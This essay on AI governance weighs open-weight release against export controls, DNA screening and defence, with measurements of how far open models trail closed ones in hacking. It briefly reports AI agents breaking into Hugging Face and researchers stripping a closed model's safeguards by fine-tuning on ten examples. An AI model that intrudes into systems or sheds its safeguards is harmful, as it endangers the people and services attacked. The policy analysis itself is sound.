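When there are several bodies, states and companies can choose the one that suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe how companies can evade a country's rules by exploiting differences between jurisdictions. Governments then have to tolerate the evasion or develop rules that cross borders. Klein and Patrick warn that dissatisfied states may also create rival organisations. China has proposed a new body, WAICO, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes as an emerging institution in the AI regime complex.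 WAICO need not become a rival, but two incompatible release standards would let developers choose the easier one.

Dividing the task between regimes works fairly well against havens for training, because a country that wants to become one needs many thousands of chips, and the suppliers can refuse to sell them. It works much less well for publication, since any country with an internet connection can host an uploaded model. Klein and Patrick's remedy is to include rivals on at least some subjects, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023. A release standard would therefore have to be modest enough for China to accept.

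The agreements would also have mismatched thresholds, because chip conditions would depend on numbers of chips or operations, and release rules on what a model can do. As algorithms improve, a model could fall below the chip threshold and still be just as dangerous. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues more broadly that policies designed for closed models on large, trackable computers do not suit small, hidden or open ones.

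The mismatch does less harm if the release standard applies to any model with a dangerous ability, however little compute its training used. Regulators would then use the chip threshold to get early notice of large training runs, not to decide which models are dangerous. Testing every small model would be expensive, so regulators would need a cheap screening test. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also favours several layers of control, including compute thresholds and limits on access to running models, because people will find a way around any single control.

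Gaps between the bodies are harder to remove. With nobody in overall charge, each body can assume that a problem is another body's responsibility. Members could appoint a small secretariat to receive problems that fit no agreement and announce who should deal with them. It could not force anyone to act, because that power would bring it close to being the central authority that the division is meant to avoid.

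Small states would also struggle to staff several sets of meetings. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. A country that buys few advanced chips could skip the chip agreement and send its officials to the release and incident bodies, but it would still have to accept whatever the suppliers decided.

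Separate bodies might also make it harder to create a central one later, because suppliers used to deciding who gets chips would be reluctant to hand that power to a global agency. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare central and fragmented arrangements. They thought that efficiency and political power favoured a central organisation, but that it might be slow and brittle. They warned that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than remaining fragmented.

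International bodies have sometimes gained influence over time, which offers some reassurance. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its inspections became much more extensive later. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. But in each case a single body expanded its influence, whereas a central AI agency would require several bodies to surrender powers they already had. A review date in each agreement could prompt that discussion but couldn't make the suppliers agree. Waiting for a central agency before acting is also risky, because any dangerous model that a developer publishes in the meantime will stay in circulation.

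## The case for open release and defence at the point of harm

Chip clubs, treaties and release standards are all meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers. Supporters of open release expect those capabilities to reach attackers anyway, and want governments to focus on making attacks fail or do less damage. They also argue that restricting the release of model weights does harm by pushing users towards less accountable suppliers, taking tools away from defenders and concentrating power in a few companies and governments.

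Limits become less effective partly because an ability gets much cheaper to copy once somebody has it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That rate of decline is close to the threefold yearly fall in computing needs on which the MIRI draft relies.

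The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, concludes that regulators can enforce a rule about the world's best models by watching a few giant data centres, but to enforce a rule about models that reach a fixed level of danger, they would have to watch more machines every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

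The worry about suppliers mostly concerns China. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing model weights, many of these customers would probably stay with Chinese models, and any attacker could use those models too.

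Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that defenders benefited more than attackers from automated tools for finding software flaws, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Anyone could download these tools, which have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

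They also fear that serious enforcement would mean licensing open models, and perhaps hosted ones too, which would give officials lasting power over what researchers may publish. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a similar complaint about companies, warning of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents essential technology from a few firms.

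### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The argument has six main premises, and all but the last are empirical.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Support that Gomes offers |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries cannot train leading models, so open weights are one of their main routes to AI they control | Empirical | The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15% |
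| If governments restrict weights without offering a supervised alternative, users find other sources | Empirical, partly a forecast | Chip smuggling, and employees who use forbidden AI tools |
| Authorities see less of what those users do, which can cancel the gain in safety | Empirical | An inference from the same cases |
| Attackers can strip the safeguards from closed models too | Empirical | Experiments on fine-tuning |
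| Governments control physical goods better than files | Empirical | The failed attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s |
| Countries should not have to depend on a few foreign suppliers for AI | Value judgement | An appeal to sovereignty |

There is evidence that users go elsewhere, but it is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples involve chip controls and workplace bans, so neither measures what happens when a government restricts the publication of weights.

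Even if many users move, the restriction may still be worthwhile. Suppose the authorities catch 20 per cent of misusers who rent computing power from monitored cloud companies, but only 5 per cent of those who move elsewhere. A restriction then reduces successful misuse if it stops more than about 16 per cent of misusers altogether. The authorities already have almost no oversight of an attacker who runs a model on private machines, so they have little to lose there. The premise that restriction reduces oversight is therefore most convincing for businesses and governments that now use supervised services, but they are not the main danger.

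Researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model a little further. They used ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing. Closed models are therefore not automatically safe, but they may still be harder to misuse than open ones, because the company that hosts a closed model can inspect the fine-tuning examples and refuse the job.

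Gomes supports open release but, because files are so hard to control, wants governments to control the hardware through secure chips and an international body somewhat like the IAEA. Chips would log large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorised copying, so they would be much less open than the term "open-weight" suggests. Gomes accepts that the plan would miss older chips for years. The plan is closer to the global regimes described earlier than to a policy of leaving inputs alone.

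### The industry letter and tests before release

In July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, much of the technology industry signed a public letter defending open weights. It appeared in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, the company that tracked Vapor Panda. Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

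The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and repair more flaws. They ask the government to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". Many of them would profit from this, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on.

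Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. It agreed with much of the economic argument but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the tests would have to be global and include China. It also wanted to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells hosted access, which competes with free models.

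The letter leaves open whether a government may require tests before release. Its signatories support "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a model's weights have been published, it is too late to contain the model once it has been shown to cause harm.

Even AI Frontiers, which wants governments to permit powerful open models by default, would accept outside evaluation before release if necessary. Developers would share the findings with government testing institutes and document why they decided to publish, but the decision would remain theirs. The Manhattan Institute proposal would require a model to pass an independent risk evaluation before release, so a bad result would stop it. Whether a bad result can stop a release matters more than whether a proposal supports testing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House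 AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that a White House plan for voluntary reviews would have exempted open models entirely. It is hard to see a safety reason for this exemption, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

### The adaptation buffer

Instead of permanent control, Toner proposes making good use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British estimate of four to seven months for hacking.

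Defenders can gain time in two ways. Developers can delay open versions of new capabilities, which Toner supports as long as the delay is limited and targeted. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biological work. If they forecast a capability six months before it first appears, and it becomes widely available six months after that, defenders have a year. A defensive programme that takes nine months would be ready in time, but one that takes 42 months would leave people exposed for two and a half years. Another year's delay would reduce the exposure to a year and a half. If nobody starts work until the model is public, the exposure lasts 42 months however long the delay was.

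Bernardi and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the damage once a capability has spread. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so fewer attempts take place. It can train staff and limit who has access to sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, which makes whatever the criminal steals less useful.

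For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure prepare, building the newest AI into defensive software and planning for recovery. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field. She also warns that the approach could fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together.

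### Four defences and who must provide them

Some of these defences protect whoever pays for them, while others work only if nearly every supplier takes part. The table shows which is true for each of four defences.

| Defence | Who must act | Does one unprotected country expose the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and early access | AI developers, software makers and everyone who runs the software | Mostly no, except through shared suppliers and networks |
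| DNA-synthesis screening | DNA providers, makers of benchtop DNA machines and their governments | Yes, if its providers will ship abroad |
| Identity checks | Cloud companies, banks and suppliers of dangerous materials | Yes, if criminals elsewhere can use its companies |
| Incident response | Victims, software makers and national response teams | Mostly no, though poor reporting delays warnings |

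Early access lets defenders use a powerful model before the public can, so they can search their own software for flaws and software makers can write patches. This works well for a large technology company, but a school or a small hospital may have nobody to install the patches. Even a state organisation can fall behind, as the Greek case described earlier suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems.

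DNA screening applies later, when a person with a dangerous design needs the physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company making DNA or RNA to order checks the customer and compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. Many large companies do this voluntarily, but a single lax supplier can defeat the system. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, so an American law alone would leave a large gap.

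Partial screening is much more effective if criminals do not know which providers screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of providers should screen both orders and customers. They also want policies that keep a bad actor from easily identifying the providers that would let an order through. With 80 per cent coverage, an attacker who knows which providers do not screen can go straight to one of them. An attacker who has to guess has a 20 per cent chance of reaching one on the first try, and a refused order may bring a police visit. However, a determined group could place a few harmless-looking orders to find out who checks.

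Identity checks work on the same principle for other things an attacker needs. AI Frontiers mentions banks that block suspicious payments and sellers that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. These checks fail when a criminal can get the same service from a country without them. But an organisation's checks on its own staff, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to sensitive files, make it safer whatever other countries do.

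The best example of an open model helping defenders comes from incident response. In July 2026, AI agents that investigators later traced to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The Manhattan Institute reports that safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. The company finished the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Closed providers might solve this particular problem by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, but they would have to arrange this before an emergency. Recovery also depends on more ordinary measures, such as the backup systems, repair plans and compensation that Bernardi and colleagues suggest.

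### When defences take longer than the buffer

If controls provide only a few months' delay, as this view holds, defenders have only those months to prepare, and the most important biological defences take years. Anthropic worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take several years at best. It supports this with Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme that supporters of a global regime cite to show that governments can move quickly. Both uses are fair because developing a vaccine is only one part of protecting a population.

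The record on DNA screening supports this worry. Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's assessment that its Deep Research tool was close to giving novices meaningful help. The Trump administration dropped the previous American screening framework in 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement covers federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. From 13 October 2026, the American standard required providers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble a listed pathogen. Eleven days before this requirement took effect, officials still had not issued the promised guidance (Ram 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

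Progress has been slow despite support from industry and politicians. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft jointly asked Congress for safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). Senators from both parties have sponsored a screening bill. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have underinvested in resilience, and blame this partly on how many agencies and organisations have to work together.

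They reply that controls on models have the same problem, only worse. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat those controls and leave a society that had relied on them alone with no other protection. Defences can also help before they are complete. A hospital with good backups benefits immediately, and DNA screening would stop some attackers long before it covered every provider. An attack with a pathogen also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders have several chances to stop it. None of these measures requires knowing which model the attacker used.

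This reply is persuasive for most hacking, where defenders can fix systems one at a time and usually recover. It is weaker for a pandemic, because one successful attack could affect every country and a vaccine would come too late for many people. Delay is most useful when defenders use the time. The argument for defence is therefore a good reason to test models for biological capabilities and temporarily withhold the weights of those that fail, which is consistent with Toner's support for limited delays. It is a much weaker reason to restrict a model whose main danger is better phishing emails.

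### Safer open models and lighter institutions

Several American proposals would subsidise open models so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. The congressional report that Uren describes recommends a national initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities, government contracts and lawful access to leading closed models for training. Hedlin wants the government to promise developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Closed developers could also sell the right to train on their models' outputs.

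The Manhattan Institute proposes offering leading laboratories an antitrust exemption, rather than a subsidy, in return for publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. The laboratories want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Each open-weight version would have to pass a risk evaluation before release. Businesses could then plan around future releases, which they can't do while American releases are occasional and voluntary.

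A good American model would give legitimate users a more accountable supplier, but an attacker could still choose whichever model on the internet has the weakest safeguards. Hedlin's better argument is diplomatic. If both the United States and China publish leading open models, a shared safety standard would restrict both of them, and Beijing would have less reason to see it as an attempt to hold China back. That benefit depends on the two governments eventually agreeing to a standard, and for now the American government is avoiding even a domestic restriction. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

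Defence at the point of harm requires countries to cooperate on standards and emergencies, but requires little or no shared control of chips and weights. Governments could share warnings about software flaws, exchange incident reports and help poorer countries pay for better protection. Toner would still use chip export controls to limit who can build the largest computing clusters, but considers them useless for stopping somebody from setting up eight graphics processors in a basement. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise think export controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

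DNA screening would need stronger rules, because a voluntary standard lets lax suppliers stay in business. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of access to the American market. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules. A US requirement would influence foreign companies that want American customers, but not those that sell only elsewhere. ChinaTalk therefore recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI, since it is fairly easy to verify and costs AI developers little. Such an agreement would have to include every country whose companies sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, even those with no AI industry.

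## How long control of compute delays local use

A chip club, a treaty or an export ban can limit who trains advanced models, but people who cause harm through local action only need to run one. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Limits on chips therefore protect people until someone the limits don't cover gets a copy of a dangerous model.

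Researchers measure this delay as the diffusion lag, the time from when a capability first appears in a leading model to when people can run it locally. Controls on chips would come close to preventing local harm if the lag were ten years, but they only postpone it if the lag is six months.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This method favours open models, because the researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When they required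 its main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both estimates may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public tests, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

For hacking, the most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically trained beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's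 closed model Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from simulated networks. One represents a company with about 20 computers, on which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

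AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its figures, so they can't be used to estimate how soon open models could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI also does not claim that open models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. The American government's testing body, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because a model that matches the leading models from February can still be far behind those from June.

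It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures show it narrowing from the six to ten months measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on hacking.

### From a data centre to a desk

In August 2025, Epoch AI asked which open-weight models would fit on a single gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The card can hold a model of roughly 40 billion weights if each weight is stored in about four bits. The best open-weight models of that size matched the leading models of six to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on one combined index, about seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a ranking based on users' preferences.

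Those figures probably overstate the ability of small models, whose developers are more likely to tune them for particular tests. They also assume short tasks. The card's memory must hold a record of the text the model is working on, and Epoch estimates that this record would grow from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes for an answer of 20,000 tokens. That would leave room for only about 25 billion weights. A hacking agent may read far more text than this, so six to 12 months is better seen as a lower estimate for serious intrusions from a home computer.

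| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model with best model, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, 2025 | The same, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The same, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The same, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Best model on one gaming card with best model, general ability | 6 to 12 months |

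The strongest open models are too large for one card. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion weights, which take up over 1,080 gigabytes at Epoch's figure of 0.54 bytes per weight. Holding them would require at least 34 of these gaming cards or 14 H100s. The earlier estimate of eight chips for an intrusion assumed a far smaller model. Fourteen H100s would have cost about $440,000 in 2025, too much for most individuals but not for an intelligence service or a successful criminal group. They would also be just under the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft, so the owner would not have to register them.

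Smaller models keep improving too. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast in mid-2026 that a single RTX 5090 would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 about 18 months later. If so, the hacking ability that Opus 4.6 had in February 2026 would reach a gaming computer around the end of 2027, nearly two years later. This is one practitioner's forecast, and nobody has yet measured the lag for hacking on consumer hardware.

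### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Followers catch up partly because developers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely.

The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that computing needs fall by a factor of three each year. The estimate is based on language models trained between 2012 and 2023 and covers only their initial training on large amounts of text. Developers have since made large gains in the later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason through a problem. Epoch AI estimates a factor of about six, using a statistical analysis that separates the effects of better software and more computing.

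Direct comparisons between models give higher and less certain figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of around 10, but calls the method quite unreliable. Another calculation tracks the least compute any developer had used to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. It gives a median reduction of 16 times a year and a weighted average of almost 60, the top of the range that Barnett gives.

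Direct comparisons between models depend heavily on which earlier model is used. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 142. GLM-4.7, released ten months later, scores 145 and took 4.4 × 10^24, which is 7.5 times less. Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10^26 operations and scores 147. Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months after Grok 4, scores 148 and took 5.8 × 10^24, which is 86 times less. Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but if it is roughly right, much of that reduction is due to Grok 4 using a lot of compute for its ability.

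For local-action harm, the speed of catching up matters more than progress at the frontier, so the figure of three is probably too low. The figure of 60 is hard to believe as a lasting trend. The table applies each rate to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today and keeps the earlier assumption about the speed of a 16-chip cluster.

| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s after three years | Wait until 16 H100s could train it within a year |
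|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 7 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^23 | 11 months | 3 years |
| 16 times | 2 × 10^22 | 18 days | 1.9 years |
| 60 times | 5 × 10^20 | 8 hours | 1.3 years |

A treaty that banned runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have to lower its limit repeatedly. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the limit would have to fall below 10^24 within three years to cover the same capability. Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years.

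Small developers may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were a switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If later advances follow the same pattern, a developer with 16 chips will gain less from them than a company with 20,000. A cap on large runs might also slow the measured progress, because part of it came from companies increasing the computing they used about fourfold each year.

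Operators can also improve a finished model's results by running it longer on each problem. Barnett notes that this could make a model dangerous even if its training stayed below the limit, although the longer runs might take so much computing that only large, monitored clusters could do them.

### Followers gain access while leaders move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs don't simply let everyone catch up. In their account, money buys computing operations, and more operations improve performance. As chips and algorithms improve, followers need less money to reach any given performance (the "access effect"). The same improvements let a leader build a better model with the same spending (the "performance effect").

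Suppose the leader spends $100 million, a smaller company spends $1 million and an individual spends $10,000. If each dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective training every year as the year before, the company reaches the leader's present level in about 3.4 years and the individual in about 6.8. The leader's effective training grows at the same rate, so the relative gap between the three stays the same. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods, which would widen the gap.

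This means dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a few large companies, where a government can find them. The time before they spread, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, is much like Toner's adaptation buffer. During this period, governments could require those companies to test their models and share what they find, while defenders use their early access to the better models.

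A lead in compute is less useful when an attacker's model only has to be good enough to cause harm. Once a model can reliably help someone make a pathogen, a more capable model in a leader's data centre may not be able to produce a treatment in time. Some dangerous models also take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues note that training the protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations, so the access effect would let more actors train similar biological tools almost immediately.

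Even for hacking, defenders can have less time to prepare than the full lag. An October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where to look, so defenders also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

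Price is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given level of test performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At advertised prices, a full run in AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What chip export controls have achieved

The American government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the limits. The Trump administration stopped those sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again that summer. In December 2025, it said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200. The effect of these controls is hard to evaluate because no single policy has stayed in place for long.

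The H20 also shows why limits on processing speed affect training more than use. It has about a seventh of the H100's speed, which makes large training runs slow, but it has more memory, which helps in running large models. A standard server with eight H200s has just enough memory to hold two trillion weights at four bits each.

Chinese developers appear to be short of computing. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that, on available estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had used more than 10^26 operations, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. Epoch's speculative figure for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 25 times as high. Export controls are a likely reason for the difference, but American companies also have more money to spend on chips, which may be another.

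Chinese companies have adapted by building models that use only a small part of their network for each token, which reduces the computing needed for training. ChinaTalk points out that counting training operations makes such models look weaker than they are. A computer must usually hold the whole model in memory even when most of it is idle, so the design unintentionally helps the controls by making the model harder to run at home.

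Smuggling reduces the shortage by an uncertain amount. American prosecutors' $160 million case accounts for perhaps 5,000 chips, a small part of the 100,000 to a million H100s in the earlier estimate. The Megaspeed allegations of November 2026 suggest that smuggling continues. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could support a training run of 10^26 operations. No Chinese developer seems to have released a model trained at that scale, so the chips are probably scattered or used for other work. But 100,000 H100s could also run about 7,000 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no financial or supply records for investigators.

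A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in another country, then download the weights and run them at home on far fewer chips. Export rules that cover only hardware sales do not prevent this, and the American government withdrew the Diffusion Rule before its limits on foreign data centres took effect.

If a developer has 1/*k* as much compute as the leader, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the developer should reach the leader's present level after log *k* / log *r* years. A tenfold shortage would then cause a delay of 25 months if *r* is three, 15 months if it is six, ten months if it is 16, and just under seven months if it is 60. Smuggling or renting enough chips to reduce the shortage from tenfold to fivefold would shorten the delay by about eight months if *r* is three and two months if it is 60.

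Actual delays can be shorter than this. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less computing than GPT-5, which would imply a lag of 27 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 16 months if it improves sixfold. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, within the margin of error. The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi's developer may have tuned the model for the tests. Even so, the result suggests that followers can catch up in ways not included in the usual efficiency estimates.

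### Learning from another model's answers

One such way is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the computing that the stronger model's developer used to find out how to produce good answers.

Distillation can have a large effect. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 reasoning model to improve Qwen2.5 32B, a much smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI reports that the original Qwen model scores 47 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and the distilled model scores 62 per cent. The distilled model still fits on a single RTX 5090 graphics card.

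Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training a 33-billion-weight model on four billion tokens of collected answers would therefore take about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/100,000 of the 10^26 threshold. Sixteen H100s could finish in about 14 hours. The original small model has to be trained first, but if its weights are open, another company has already paid for that training.

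Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could develop attacks from 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Distillation could explain the gap if closed models refuse to answer the most dangerous questions, because followers could not train on those answers. Developers of hosted models could then lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking accounts that collect answers in bulk. They cannot do that when the stronger model is open, since anyone can generate its answers in private.

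### Delay, prevention or neither

The effect of limiting an actor's chips depends on what that actor is trying to do.

| Aim | Effect of a chip limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model from scratch | Delay of about seven months to two years for a tenfold shortage | Efficiency gains gradually make up for missing chips |
| Catch up by distillation | Short delay at most | The extra training can take a few chips less than a day |
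| Run a very large published model | Delay for individuals, little effect on well-funded groups | The weights need about 14 data-centre chips |
| Run a small published model | Neither delay nor prevention | One gaming card is enough |
| Build a small biological model | Neither delay nor prevention | Training can fall far below any proposed limit |

Chip controls could prevent local harm only if they stopped everybody, including the present leaders, from training the dangerous model. Barnett considers this much easier than containing a finished model, because the weights of the best open models total only about one terabyte and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. But he thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research like those in the MIRI draft.

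The evidence suggests that controls aimed only at followers do delay them. Followers trail the leading developers by four to seven months in hacking, but it is unclear how much of that lag comes from chip limits, because followers would probably have trailed somewhat without them. The lag also exists only because the leading developers keep their weights private. If one published its best model, well-funded attackers could have it the same day, whatever chip controls were in force.

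## What publishing a model's weights changes

A rule against publishing dangerous weights could supplement chip controls, but it can prevent only the harm that publication makes possible beyond what hosted models, older open models and ordinary tools already allow. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk.

*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of 18 experts with a wide range of views on open models. They agreed that release decisions should depend on marginal risks and benefits, but left open which baseline a release should be compared with. They also tentatively concluded that there was no compelling evidence that any major company had published an open model it clearly should have kept private. This judgement dates from July 2024, more than two years before Vapor Panda's campaign.

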